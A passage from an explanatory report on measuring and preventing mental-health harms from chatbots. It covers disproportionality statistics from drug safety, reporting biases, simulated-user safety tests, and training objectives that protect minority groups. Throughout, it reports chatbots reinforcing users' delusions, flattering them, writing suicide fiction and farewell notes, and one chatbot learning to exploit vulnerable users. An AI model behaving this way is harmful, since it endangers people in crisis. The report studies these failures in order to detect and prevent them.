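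Haguinet and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by basing the IC's prior partly on reports of medically related events with the same drug. Their version flagged 57% of the later label changes instead of 50%, on average five months sooner. But false alarms also rose, from about 25% to 32% of the pairings that never reached a label. For a chatbot, a few mania reports might similarly lower the number of delusion reports needed to raise an alarm.

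### Deciding what to count

A drug regulator knows roughly what belongs in each cell of the table. For chatbots, someone would have to decide.

| Part of the analysis | Medicine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Ingredient, brand, batch | Model, version, system prompt, memory setting, persona |
| Exposure | Dose and dates | Hours of use and dates, for each version the person used |
| Event | A symptom or diagnosis | What happened to the person, and what the chatbot did |
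| Vocabulary | A shared medical dictionary | The same dictionary for the person, but no settled equivalent for the chatbot's behaviour |
| Comparison set | All other drugs, or drugs for the same illness | All other chatbots, chatbots with similar uses, or earlier versions |

Even a model's name and version may not identify the product precisely enough. One model can help with tax returns under one system prompt and play a jealous girlfriend under another, and a memory feature can carry a user's suspicions from one day's conversation into the next. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles and found that the chatbot acted as a companion or friend in 39 of them and as a romantic or sexual partner in 12.

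If the regulator analyses every combination separately, most will have too few reports, but if it lumps them all together, one dangerous persona will be hidden among a thousand harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to record every detail in each report, analyse broad groups first, and look inside a group when it produces a signal. The regulator would also have to standardise product names. Haguinet and colleagues found 533,032 different product names in FAERS and had to match them to standard ones, and the public will be at least as inconsistent in naming chatbots, with entries such as "chat gpt", "4o" and "the AI on my phone".

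A reporting system also needs a definition of an adverse event. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that none of the studies it covered had explicitly defined one for a chatbot. Drug regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which gives each symptom or diagnosis a standard term. MedDRA can describe a delusion or a suicide attempt, but it was built for medicines, so a regulator would need a second set of terms for what the chatbot did, such as confirming a user's belief that they are being persecuted or discouraging them from seeing a doctor.

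Coders can scatter similar cases even when they use a standard dictionary. In MedDRA, swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye are far apart. Chatbot cases may be harder to classify. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, some users report a "spiritual awakening" that can badly destabilise them even though nobody recognises it as mental illness. If coders split six similar reports evenly among "delusion", "mania" and "religious experience", each term gets only two reports, one short of the minimum.

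The choice of comparison set can create a signal or remove one. Most complaints about a coding assistant concern bad code, so almost any companion app will look dangerous beside it. Comparing companion apps with one another is fairer, because their users want similar things. Comparing a chatbot with its own earlier version also helps, because many of the users are the same people. Drug analysts face the same choice. In *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, Liang (2025) searched for drugs linked to a severe form of muscle breakdown and found an adjusted ROR of 11 for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam. But seizures can themselves break down muscle, so Liang recommends comparing levetiracetam with other epilepsy drugs.

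### Updates without notice

Chatbot users usually cannot tell exactly which version they used, whereas a report about a medicine can include the batch number printed on the packet. The company may have changed the model without telling users. During an A/B test, two people who open the same app at the same moment may be talking to different models.

Missing version details weaken a signal. Suppose delusions normally make up 2% of the reports about a chatbot, and a faulty version raises this to 8% for the four days before the company withdraws it. An analyst who knows the version sees four times the usual share. One who knows only the month sees

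(4 × 8% + 26 × 2%) / 30 = 2.8%

which is 1.4 times the usual share and easy to dismiss.

Harm may also develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and they may use several versions of the chatbot in that time. A regulator that counts only the version in use at the moment of crisis could blame the wrong one. Liang's study has a similar weakness because it counts only the main suspect drug in each report. The study's highest adjusted ROR, about 174, is for gemfibrozil, a cholesterol drug, but Liang thinks much of this reflects statins the patients were also taking.

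One partial answer is to compare a product with its own recent past. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues, 2017) describes a method built for EMA to catch problems that start suddenly, such as faulty manufacturing or a new form of abuse. It uses the previous six months of reports for a drug and an event to predict the next month's number, and raises an alarm if the actual number is much higher. In a test on past data, it found 8 of 13 known problems. A chatbot regulator could use this method without knowing when the chatbot was updated, and a sudden rise in reports might reveal an update. But the regulator would need daily or weekly counts to catch a version that lasts four days, and a rise could also mean that the chatbot had gained users or been in the news.

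A better solution is a report button in the chatbot itself that attaches the version, system prompt and memory setting, but this needs the company's help. Dai and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a company that runs its own reporting system knows when it changed the product but may ignore the results, while an outside body can bring public or legal pressure but knows almost nothing beyond what people send it. A regulator can therefore start collecting reports without a company's consent, but it will struggle to analyse them by version unless the law requires companies to supply those details.

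### Publicity and under-reporting

In the invented table, suppose a television programme about model A and delusions prompts 40 more people to report delusions they had already had. Model A now has 80 delusion reports out of 540:

PRR = (80 / 540) / (60 / 4,500) ≈ 11.1

The ratio has almost doubled, although the model is no more dangerous than it was before the programme. Drug analysts call this notoriety bias. Liang suspects that it inflates the figures for statins, whose effect on muscles doctors have known about for years.

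General publicity distorts the comparison much less. If a programme about chatbots as a whole doubled the delusion reports for every model, model A would have 80 delusion reports out of 540 and the other models together would have 120 out of 4,560. The PRR would fall to 5.6, and the ROR would be unchanged at 6.4.

The ROR is also unaffected by some kinds of under-reporting. Suppose users of model A report one problem in twenty, and users of other models report one in ten. Both of model A's counts fall by the same proportion, so the odds are unchanged. If people are half as likely to report a delusion as a billing error, whichever chatbot they use, that difference cancels out too. The ROR misleads only when something changes how often people report one harm with one product, as the television programme did.

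Unfortunately, a harmful chatbot may prevent reports of the harm it causes. A user who believes that the chatbot has revealed the truth to him sees nothing to report. If model A is so convincing that only half of its delusion cases reach the regulator, while all of the other models' cases do, it will have 20 delusion reports out of 480 and its PRR will be 3.1 instead of 6.0. At the extreme, the most persuasive model could look safer than the rest. Reports from relatives and doctors reduce this bias, since they don't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot. Such reports are least likely for people who live alone or hide what they are doing.

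Analysts can test whether publicity produced a signal by leaving out reports that arrived after a prominent story, or by checking whether the harm began before the story appeared. A signal that predates the publicity is more credible. Neither check works well if the news coverage started first, and the early reports may be too few to analyse.

### Masking, duplicates and chance

A product notorious for one harm can attract so many reports that it hides the signal for that harm in other products. If the invented table also included a companion app with 500 delusion reports out of 1,500, the comparison group would have 560 delusion reports out of 6,000, or 9.3%. Model A's PRR would fall from 6.0 to 0.86, and its signal would disappear even though its own reports hadn't changed. Repeating the analysis without the companion app restores the signal, but the analyst has to think of doing this,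 and a large database may contain several such products.

A second form of masking would particularly affect ChatGPT, which featured in 51 of Chung and colleagues' 71 articles (72%). If ChatGPT also accounted for 72% of a regulator's reports, its expected count for any harm would be 72% of all reports of that harm. Even if every report of a harm concerned ChatGPT, the observed count would be only 1.4 times the expected count, and the IC could not exceed about 0.5. The PRR has no such limit, because it compares ChatGPT only with other products. Treating each version of ChatGPT as a separate product would also help.

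Duplicate reports make weak evidence look strong. When a teenager dies, the parents, a doctor and the company may each file a report. Liang removed repeated entries with the same case number, which catches updated reports but not separate ones about the same person. Chung and colleagues' 71 articles covered only 36 cases. Ten of the articles concerned Character AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and eight of those reported a suicide. Among the articles about other chatbots with a recorded outcome, 27 of 51 reported one. Treating each article as a separate report would give a PRR of 1.5 for suicide with Character AI, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.3, which narrowly passes the European test. If each case had appeared twice, which was about the average, correcting for the duplicates would reduce the lower limit to 0.85, and the result would fail the test.

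Analysts look for duplicate reports by comparing dates, ages and places. Vague reports are hard to match, and privacy rules may require removing the details that would reveal a match. With chatbots, a reference number for each conversation could make this easier by linking every report about it.

Making many comparisons produces false signals even when the reports are perfect. A chatbot regulator that tracked 10 models, each with 5 versions, 2 memory settings and 10 personas, would have 1,000 products. With 100 possible harms, it would test 100,000 pairings of a product and a harm. If none of the products caused any harm and each pairing had a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck, the regulator would get about 2,500 false signals. The minimum of three reports would remove many of them, since most pairings would have no reports.

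Liang used the Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons, and also required more than 100 cases per drug. Fifty-six drugs still passed. This standard suits a database with 36,225 reports of muscle breakdown, but it would miss almost any new harm from a chatbot. Tan and colleagues describe less strict methods that limit the expected share of signals that are false instead of trying to avoid them all. For severe harms, a regulator might reasonably accept a larger share of false alarms if it has enough clinicians to read the cases.

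### Why the ratio is not a risk

Model A's PRR of 6.0 compares shares of reports. The formula does not include the number of users, so the result does not mean that Model A's users are six times as likely to develop a delusion.

Suppose model A has 10 million users and the other models together have 5 million. Model A then has 4 delusion reports per million users, and the others have 12. Model A's users are a third as likely to report a delusion, but its PRR is 6.0 because the gap is even wider for other problems, with 46 reports per million users for model A and 888 for the others.

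The PRR can also fall when a product gets worse. If a bug in model A started deleting people's files and led to 500 more reports, delusions would make up 40 of its 1,000 reports instead of 40 of 500. The PRR would fall from 6.0 to 3.0 without any change in the number of people with delusions.

Drug research gives a real example of the gap. In Liang's analysis, the dementia drug donepezil had an adjusted ROR of 8.9 for muscle breakdown. A study in Ontario followed older adults who had started donepezil or one of two similar drugs. In the next 30 days, 0.06% of those on donepezil went to hospital with muscle breakdown, compared with 0.02% of the others. After adjustment, the odds were 2.2 times as high for those on donepezil. The 8.9 and the 2.2 use different comparison groups, so they need not match. Liang also thinks the 8.9 is too high because people with dementia are frail and often fall,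 which can damage muscle whatever drug they take.

Reporting ratios sometimes reflect real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects in which the ratios correlated with the relative risks measured in observational research. However, the researchers chose pairs with enough evidence to justify regulatory action, so little can be inferred from the result about new signals.

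Specialists in drug safety complain that published studies often treat these ratios as proof of cause or use them to rank drugs by danger. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* calls this "spin" and warns that it can cause unjustified alarm. In response, 34 experts agreed on a 14-item checklist for publishing such work, which *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains. People would be strongly tempted to misuse chatbot ratios in the same way, since a claim like "six times as many delusions" would attract news coverage and help competitors market their own products.

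### Analyses of chatbot reports so far

Nobody appears to have published a PRR, an ROR or an information component for reports of harm from chatbots. The existing studies mostly describe or count cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 volunteered accounts and did not try to estimate prevalence or establish cause. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Between 2024 and 2025, the number rose from 2 to 12 in one public database and from 8 to 77 in another. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, but they also gained users and attracted far more press coverage.

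The closest thing to a disproportionality analysis uses complaints on Reddit. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model sorted the problems into seven types of risk, such as privacy, reliability and safety. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 87% of a sample of 200. The researchers compared the number of complaints of each type about each chatbot with the number expected if type and chatbot were unrelated. The IC is based on the same comparison.

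ChatGPT had more safety complaints than expected, while Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen all had fewer. ChatGPT's residual, a measure of how surprising the excess was, was +9.74, and anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. But a residual grows with the amount of data, so it is a poor guide to the size of the excess. Li and colleagues' totals suggest that ChatGPT had roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as many safety complaints as expected. Model A in the invented table has a similar residual, about 10, but four times as many complaints as expected.

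Li and colleagues' safety category is also too broad to reveal much about severe harm. It includes people who grieved when an update changed a chatbot they thought of as a friend, along with gory stories and bad advice about website security. Newspaper coverage of ChatGPT's effect on people's minds gave Reddit users reason to discuss it too, and one person could complain many times. The researchers say their results point to where problems may lie, and they do not claim that any chatbot caused those problems.

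## The case for preventing harm before release

Scanning and reporting both work only after somebody has got into trouble. A detector flags a conversation after the chatbot has agreed with a user that the neighbours are spies, and a report usually arrives even later. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) complain that companies have mostly acted after harm occurred. Character AI added suicide prevention features after a lawsuit, and OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after cases of psychosis came to light.

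People who favour prevention think this is the wrong approach for a product whose maker can change its behaviour before anyone uses it. A chatbot company can have a language model play a suicidal teenager thousands of times and see how its chatbot replies, without putting a teenager at risk. A drug company cannot invent a patient with a rare liver condition to test a tablet on. The chatbot company can also change the training objective to give harm to a small group more weight than the group's size alone would give it.

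Simulation lets testers study rare situations without having to find them in real conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a tester who read a million messages at random would find about 100 that do. If the tester simulated a million messages instead, all of them could come from conversations with simulated users in crisis.

### Simulated users in crisis

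Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of about that size on 31 August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and others. The variants dated from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the effects of the rest are less clear.

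Simulated users can be poor stand-ins for real ones. In PRISM-X, they flattered chatbots far more than people did. Transluce tried to make its simulated users talk more like real people by using patterns from real chats. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations themselves. So although the test put no real user at risk, it still relied on companies scanning conversations.

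Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining failures tended to occur when the user presented the crisis as a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the user was writing about their own death, and they sometimes struggled with role-play on the subject. A few helped write farewell notes to relatives. Axios adds that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model urges the user to seek support and then writes the story anyway, whereas older systems were more likely to write it without that advice. A test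 that only checked for a hotline number would pass the newer reply despite its harmful content.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that while she was doing this research, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. This is one anecdote, but it shows that the weakness also exists outside the simulation.

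### Companion apps at two stages of a crisis

Most tests of this kind cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In October 2026, researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the safety organisation FAR.AI published a comparison that included companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes 960 conversations held through the products' public chat interfaces. A language model played six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide without a plan, and explicitly planning it. For each character and stage, this model held ten 20-turn conversations with every product.

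A second language model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, shaming the user or posing as a substitute for professional care. Liao and colleagues counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it had at least five flags.

| Product | High-intensity harm |
|---|---|
| Character AI, "Therapist" persona | 92.5% |
| Character AI, "Bully Cheerleader" persona | 86.7% |
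| Character AI, "Best Friend" persona | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Each percentage comes from 120 conversations, so chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude, but not the gap between either of them and the companion apps. Even Claude received at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations.

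The products also reacted differently when the user began to plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of flags per conversation rose from 6 to 18. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check the judge's verdicts on the conversations. The judge also comes from the company that makes GPT-5.5, and Liao and colleagues concede that a single judge may favour some providers. Such a bias would have to be very strong to explain why Grok's rate was five times GPT-5.5's. Both are general chatbots built with broadly similar technology, so the comparison supports the view that companies can prevent much of this harm. It does not show how, because the difference might come from training, system prompts or product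 design.

### Training objectives for the worst-off

A company can learn from testing that its chatbot fails a small group, but ordinary preference training creates little pressure to fix the failure because it maximises an average. Researchers have proposed several training objectives that would create that pressure.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) borrows an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should maximise the welfare of whoever has least. The company trains a separate preference model for each group of raters and then looks for the chatbot that maximises

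(lowest average score given by any group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

In the earlier example of outvoted harm, average approval rose even though approval among the harmed 2% fell from 0.60 to 0. If approval is the score, the lowest group average also falls to 0, so max-min training rejects the update. In practice, preference models' scores have no natural zero, so the company would also have to decide how to compare scores across groups.

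Group-robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without separate preference models. It trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, as direct preference optimisation does, but changes how much each group counts. The survey *RLHF* (2025) gives the objective as

minimise over chatbots, maximise over weights: Σ (weight of group g × loss of group g) + λ × drift

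The loss measures how badly the chatbot's implied preferences predict a group's choices. The weights add up to 1 and shift during training towards the group with the highest loss.

Take the man who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him. Suppose 98% of raters always choose "Agree" over "Explain", and 2% always choose "Explain". Let p be the predicted probability that a rater prefers "Agree". The loss is −ln p for the majority and −ln(1 − p) for the minority. Leaving out the drift penalty, the best fits are:

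| Training | p | Loss of the 98% | Loss of the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Group-robust | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Group-robust training ends up giving the two groups equal weight, so each minority rater counts 49 times as much as a majority rater. This only partly protects the minority, because in direct preference optimisation, training with a p of 0.50 leaves the odds between the two answers where they were in the starting model. The majority no longer pushes the chatbot towards agreeing with the man, but if the starting model already agreed with him, the trained chatbot will still do so.

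### Penalising the worst outcomes

A third approach works on the tail of bad outcomes instead of on groups. Its measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define it for a score Z and a fraction α as

CVaR_α(Z) = average of Z over its worst fraction α

With α at 1, this is the ordinary average. With α at 0.1, only the worst tenth counts. Suppose "Agree" is worth 10 to the 98% and −20 to the 2%, while "Explain" is worth 9 to everyone. "Agree" has the better average, 9.4 against 9. But the worst tenth of users consists of the 2% at −20 and another 8% at 10, so the tail average for "Agree" is

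(2 × −20 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 4

The tail average for "Explain" is still 9, so the company would choose "Explain".

Chaudhary and colleagues brought this measure to language models in 2024. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports their tests on two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Liu and colleagues' version trains a single model and lets the operator change α while it is in use. This model performed about as well as models trained separately for each α, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters.

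However, Liu and colleagues take the tail over the answers a chatbot might give to a prompt, not over the people who might receive them. This helps when one answer in a hundred is dreadful and the rest are sound, but not when the same answer suits 98% of users and injures the others. "Agree" has only one score, which is high because most raters like it, so it never appears in the tail.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a less cautious setting for creative writing, so the model isn't needlessly dull. But Transluce found recent models weak in that area, so a company that followed this suggestion would need another safeguard for fiction about the user's own death.

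Training also can't discourage bad answers unless they come up during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself, which may rarely produce the worst ones. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts. The paper proposes training a second sampler to look for low-scoring answers.

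### Small groups and missing labels

Max-min and group-robust training both require raters to be sorted into groups. If a company using max-min training does not know which group each rater belongs to, an algorithm can first sort them into clusters, but the clusters may not match the people at risk. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that max-min training also works poorly when the group it is meant to protect is small. They repeated a max-min experiment on film reviews in which most people wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The method brought the minority close to parity with the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the population. A smaller group supplies too few comparisons to train a good preference model of its own.

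Mukherjee and colleagues' solution is to use everyone's data to learn the traits that all groups value, and to use a group's own data only to learn how important each trait is to that group. This improved the win rate by up to 20% over ordinary max-min training. It should work best for a minority that wants much the same things as everyone else. Shared data helps less with a group that reacts to agreement in a way nobody else does.

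A chatbot that knows something about its users can give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single system that gives different groups different mixes of answers, and prove that it does well for every group at once. They measure distortion (lower is better) within each group. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix.

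The guarantee covers only groups that the company named before training, and the company must know who belongs to them in training and in use. The number of comparisons needed also rises as the smallest group shrinks. For the same accuracy, a group of 1 in 10,000 users needs 2,000 times as many as a group of 1 in 5.

A company can easily ask people about their taste in coffee, but someone who is becoming delusional usually doesn't know it and is unlikely to tick a box saying so. The company could guess from their messages, but then it would be building a list of its most vulnerable users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot learned to exploit that information.

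### When the harmed users approve

None of these objectives helps if the harmed users approve of the harmful responses. In the earlier example of approved harm, approval started at 0.60 in both groups and rose only among the harmed 2%. The lowest group average therefore stays at 0.60, and max-min training does not penalise the update. If the harmed group's approval had started lower, say at 0.50, the update would have raised the lowest average to 0.60, and max-min training would have favoured it.

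Group-robust training does no better, because both groups choose "Agree" and neither has a high loss. Looking at the lowest ratings would miss people harmed by answers they loved, because those ratings come from people who disliked an answer. A system that gives each group what it prefers would tell vulnerable users what they want to hear while giving everyone else sound advice.

These objectives therefore address only outvoted harm. For approved harm, training needs a standard that does not come from users' ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a mistake in learning them. If that is right, reweighting the raters will not remove it. A company could instead subtract a penalty from the score whenever the chatbot agrees with the user. According to the paper, this is relatively straightforward if a reliable detector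 of agreement exists, and the harder question is whether a company can do it without losing the other benefits of preference training. A penalty on all agreement would also lower the score when the chatbot agrees with people who are right.

Clinicians' definitions offer a more precise standard. A judge that follows them can mark down a reply for reinforcing a delusion even if the simulated user enjoyed it. A company could use simulated users to find failures, penalise those failures in training, and then retest the chatbot with the same users. It would have to keep some simulated users and judging rules out of training, or the chatbot might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer.

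### Harms that nobody thought to simulate

People usually design simulated users around harms they have already heard of. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built their test from 18 documented cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of every case for each of 24 demographic groups, making 2,160 scenarios. A judge classed 37% of the four tested models' replies as making harm more likely, although it assessed each reply without the earlier conversation. The method relied on 18 people having already come to serious harm, and it would not have helped prevent a seventh kind of harm, just as more trials of thalidomide would not have revealed birth defects if none had included pregnant women.

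Supporters can reply that a test can uncover more than its designers put in. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues started with the case of a man whose attachment to a chatbot had turned into aggression, and from it generated a scenario in which a chatbot encourages a teenager's resentment of his parents' limits on screen time. Transluce found the problem with suicide fiction while running its evaluation. "There are always going to be failures," Schwettmann told Axios, and she thinks the answer is to anticipate them instead of trying to build a perfect model. These examples are a good argument that testing can find variants of known harms, but they give less reason to expect it to find a kind of harm that nobody has yet described.

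### Failure rates in hard cases

A test full of difficult cases does not show how often a chatbot fails in real use. Suppose a model reinforces delusions in 36% of hard conversations and 2% of ordinary ones. Its overall rate is 5.4% if one in ten real conversations with delusional users is hard, and 19% if half are. Liao and colleagues' figures have the same limit, because half of the conversations in their study involve a user who is planning suicide, and that share isn't meant to match real traffic.

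The tests are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often harm occurs. Transluce tested every model with the same set of simulated users, so a difference between models cannot come from a difference in users, as it could with real conversations. That is enough for a company deciding which version to launch. To estimate how often harm occurs, the company would have to weight each simulated user by how common such conversations are, which it could learn only from real conversations.

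### Test interfaces and consumer apps

Most testers use an application programming interface (API), which lets software message a model directly. The public uses apps, which may add a hidden system prompt, memory, filters or a different version of the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes by sending identical prompts through both within seconds of each other. It covered seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and nine benchmarks, including one for moral sycophancy. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the API's settings did not reliably remove the gap.

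For delusions, the gap between the API and the app can be much larger and can go either way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half through ChatGPT. A language model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app.

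With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce also compared apps with APIs. It found that the apps add banners with crisis resources, but their models are not generally safer. Testers therefore cannot assume that an app's extra safeguards will make up for a bad API result.

The obvious remedy is to test the app itself, as Liao and colleagues did. A company can do this before release, though outsiders usually have to wait until afterward. Even tests of apps tend to leave out features that may matter. Wang and colleagues switched off memory, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so neither team tested a chatbot that remembers suspicions a user voiced in earlier conversations.

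These differences also affect estimates of how much newer models have improved. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, because OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. If the API version was nearly twice as bad as the one people used, as Kirgis and colleagues found, Transluce's comparison overstates the improvement. But Kirgis and colleagues also compared the models in the app, where GPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but the choice of interface does not seem to explain all of the improvement.

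Results on real transcripts are more mixed. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They gave newer models each conversation up to a given message and had them write the next reply. Every model reinforced delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but newer and larger models were not consistently better than older and smaller ones.

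GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, also did much better when Moore and colleagues ran it again. They had picked harmful conversations, so new replies from the same model would tend to look milder. The original chatbots may also have had memories or system prompts that the test left out. Some of a newer model's apparent improvement over the transcripts may therefore have nothing to do with the model, and the test may understate how often the same model would reinforce delusions in an app.

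A good result can also go out of date when the model changes. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with a public benchmark's from August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same API model name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the helpful behaviour was about ten times as common. This change was an improvement, but a company could make a model worse just as quietly, so it would have to repeat its tests with every update.

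## How rare a harm can be measured, and how soon

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is hard to check because, at that rate, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The number of false alarms depends mostly on the detector's specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged.

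### False alarms at low prevalence

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and 99% specificity scans a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) are in crisis.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 630 / 10,623, or about 6%. A company that published the raw count would put prevalence at 1.06%, fifteen times the true figure. Perfect recall, catching all 700 people, would raise precision only to 6.5%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to 999 and raise precision to 39%.

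OpenAI's detector must be more specific than this one if 0.07% is the raw share of users it flagged, because its false alarms cannot outnumber its flags. But even a tiny error rate would change the estimate. At 90% recall, the true prevalence is about 0.08% if the detector never raises a false alarm, but about 0.02% if it wrongly flags 0.05% of users. Errors also accumulate over a user's messages. If each user sends 50 messages a week, a detector that wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000 will wrongly flag about 1 in 2,000 users (0.05%) each week.

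### Correcting the count

A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if nobody were in crisis, and the denominator adjusts for missed cases. In the example, (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) gives 0.0007, the true rate of 0.07%.

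The correction is only as accurate as the company's estimate of specificity. The next table uses the same 10,623 flags and varies only that estimate.

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.90% | −0.04% |
| 98.95% | 0.01% |
| 99.00% | 0.07% |
| 99.05% | 0.13% |
| 99.10% | 0.18% |

If the figure for specificity is off by 0.05 percentage points, the estimated rate of harm nearly doubles or falls almost to zero. To measure specificity that precisely, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 150,000 harmless conversations.

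Impossible negative results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a language model's judgments about whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A reader could mistake that zero for evidence of no harm, so it should be reported with an uncertainty interval.

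Poor recall causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a customer-service-style system that carries out transactions. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had no flagged defects to scale up.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the detector's own uncertainty. Write F for the flagged share of n scanned cases, P for the corrected prevalence, S for specificity measured on m₀ harmless examples, and R for recall measured on m₁ harmful ones. The variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

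[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + P² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)²

With a million users scanned, 10,000 harmless examples and 500 harmful ones, the 95% interval around an estimated prevalence of 0.07% runs from zero to almost 0.3%. About 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, and almost none from recall, because the formula multiplies the uncertainty about recall by the square of the very small prevalence.

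Lee and colleagues therefore recommend first labelling a pilot set of about ten harmful and ten harmless examples, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. A detector this specific would usually make no mistakes on ten harmless examples, so the pilot would have to be much larger. Their correction still works if the labelled set contains a larger share of harmful conversations than live traffic does, as long as the detector's error rate on each kind is the same in both. A labelled set full of blatant crises, for example, would make recall look too high.

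### Where to spend human reviews

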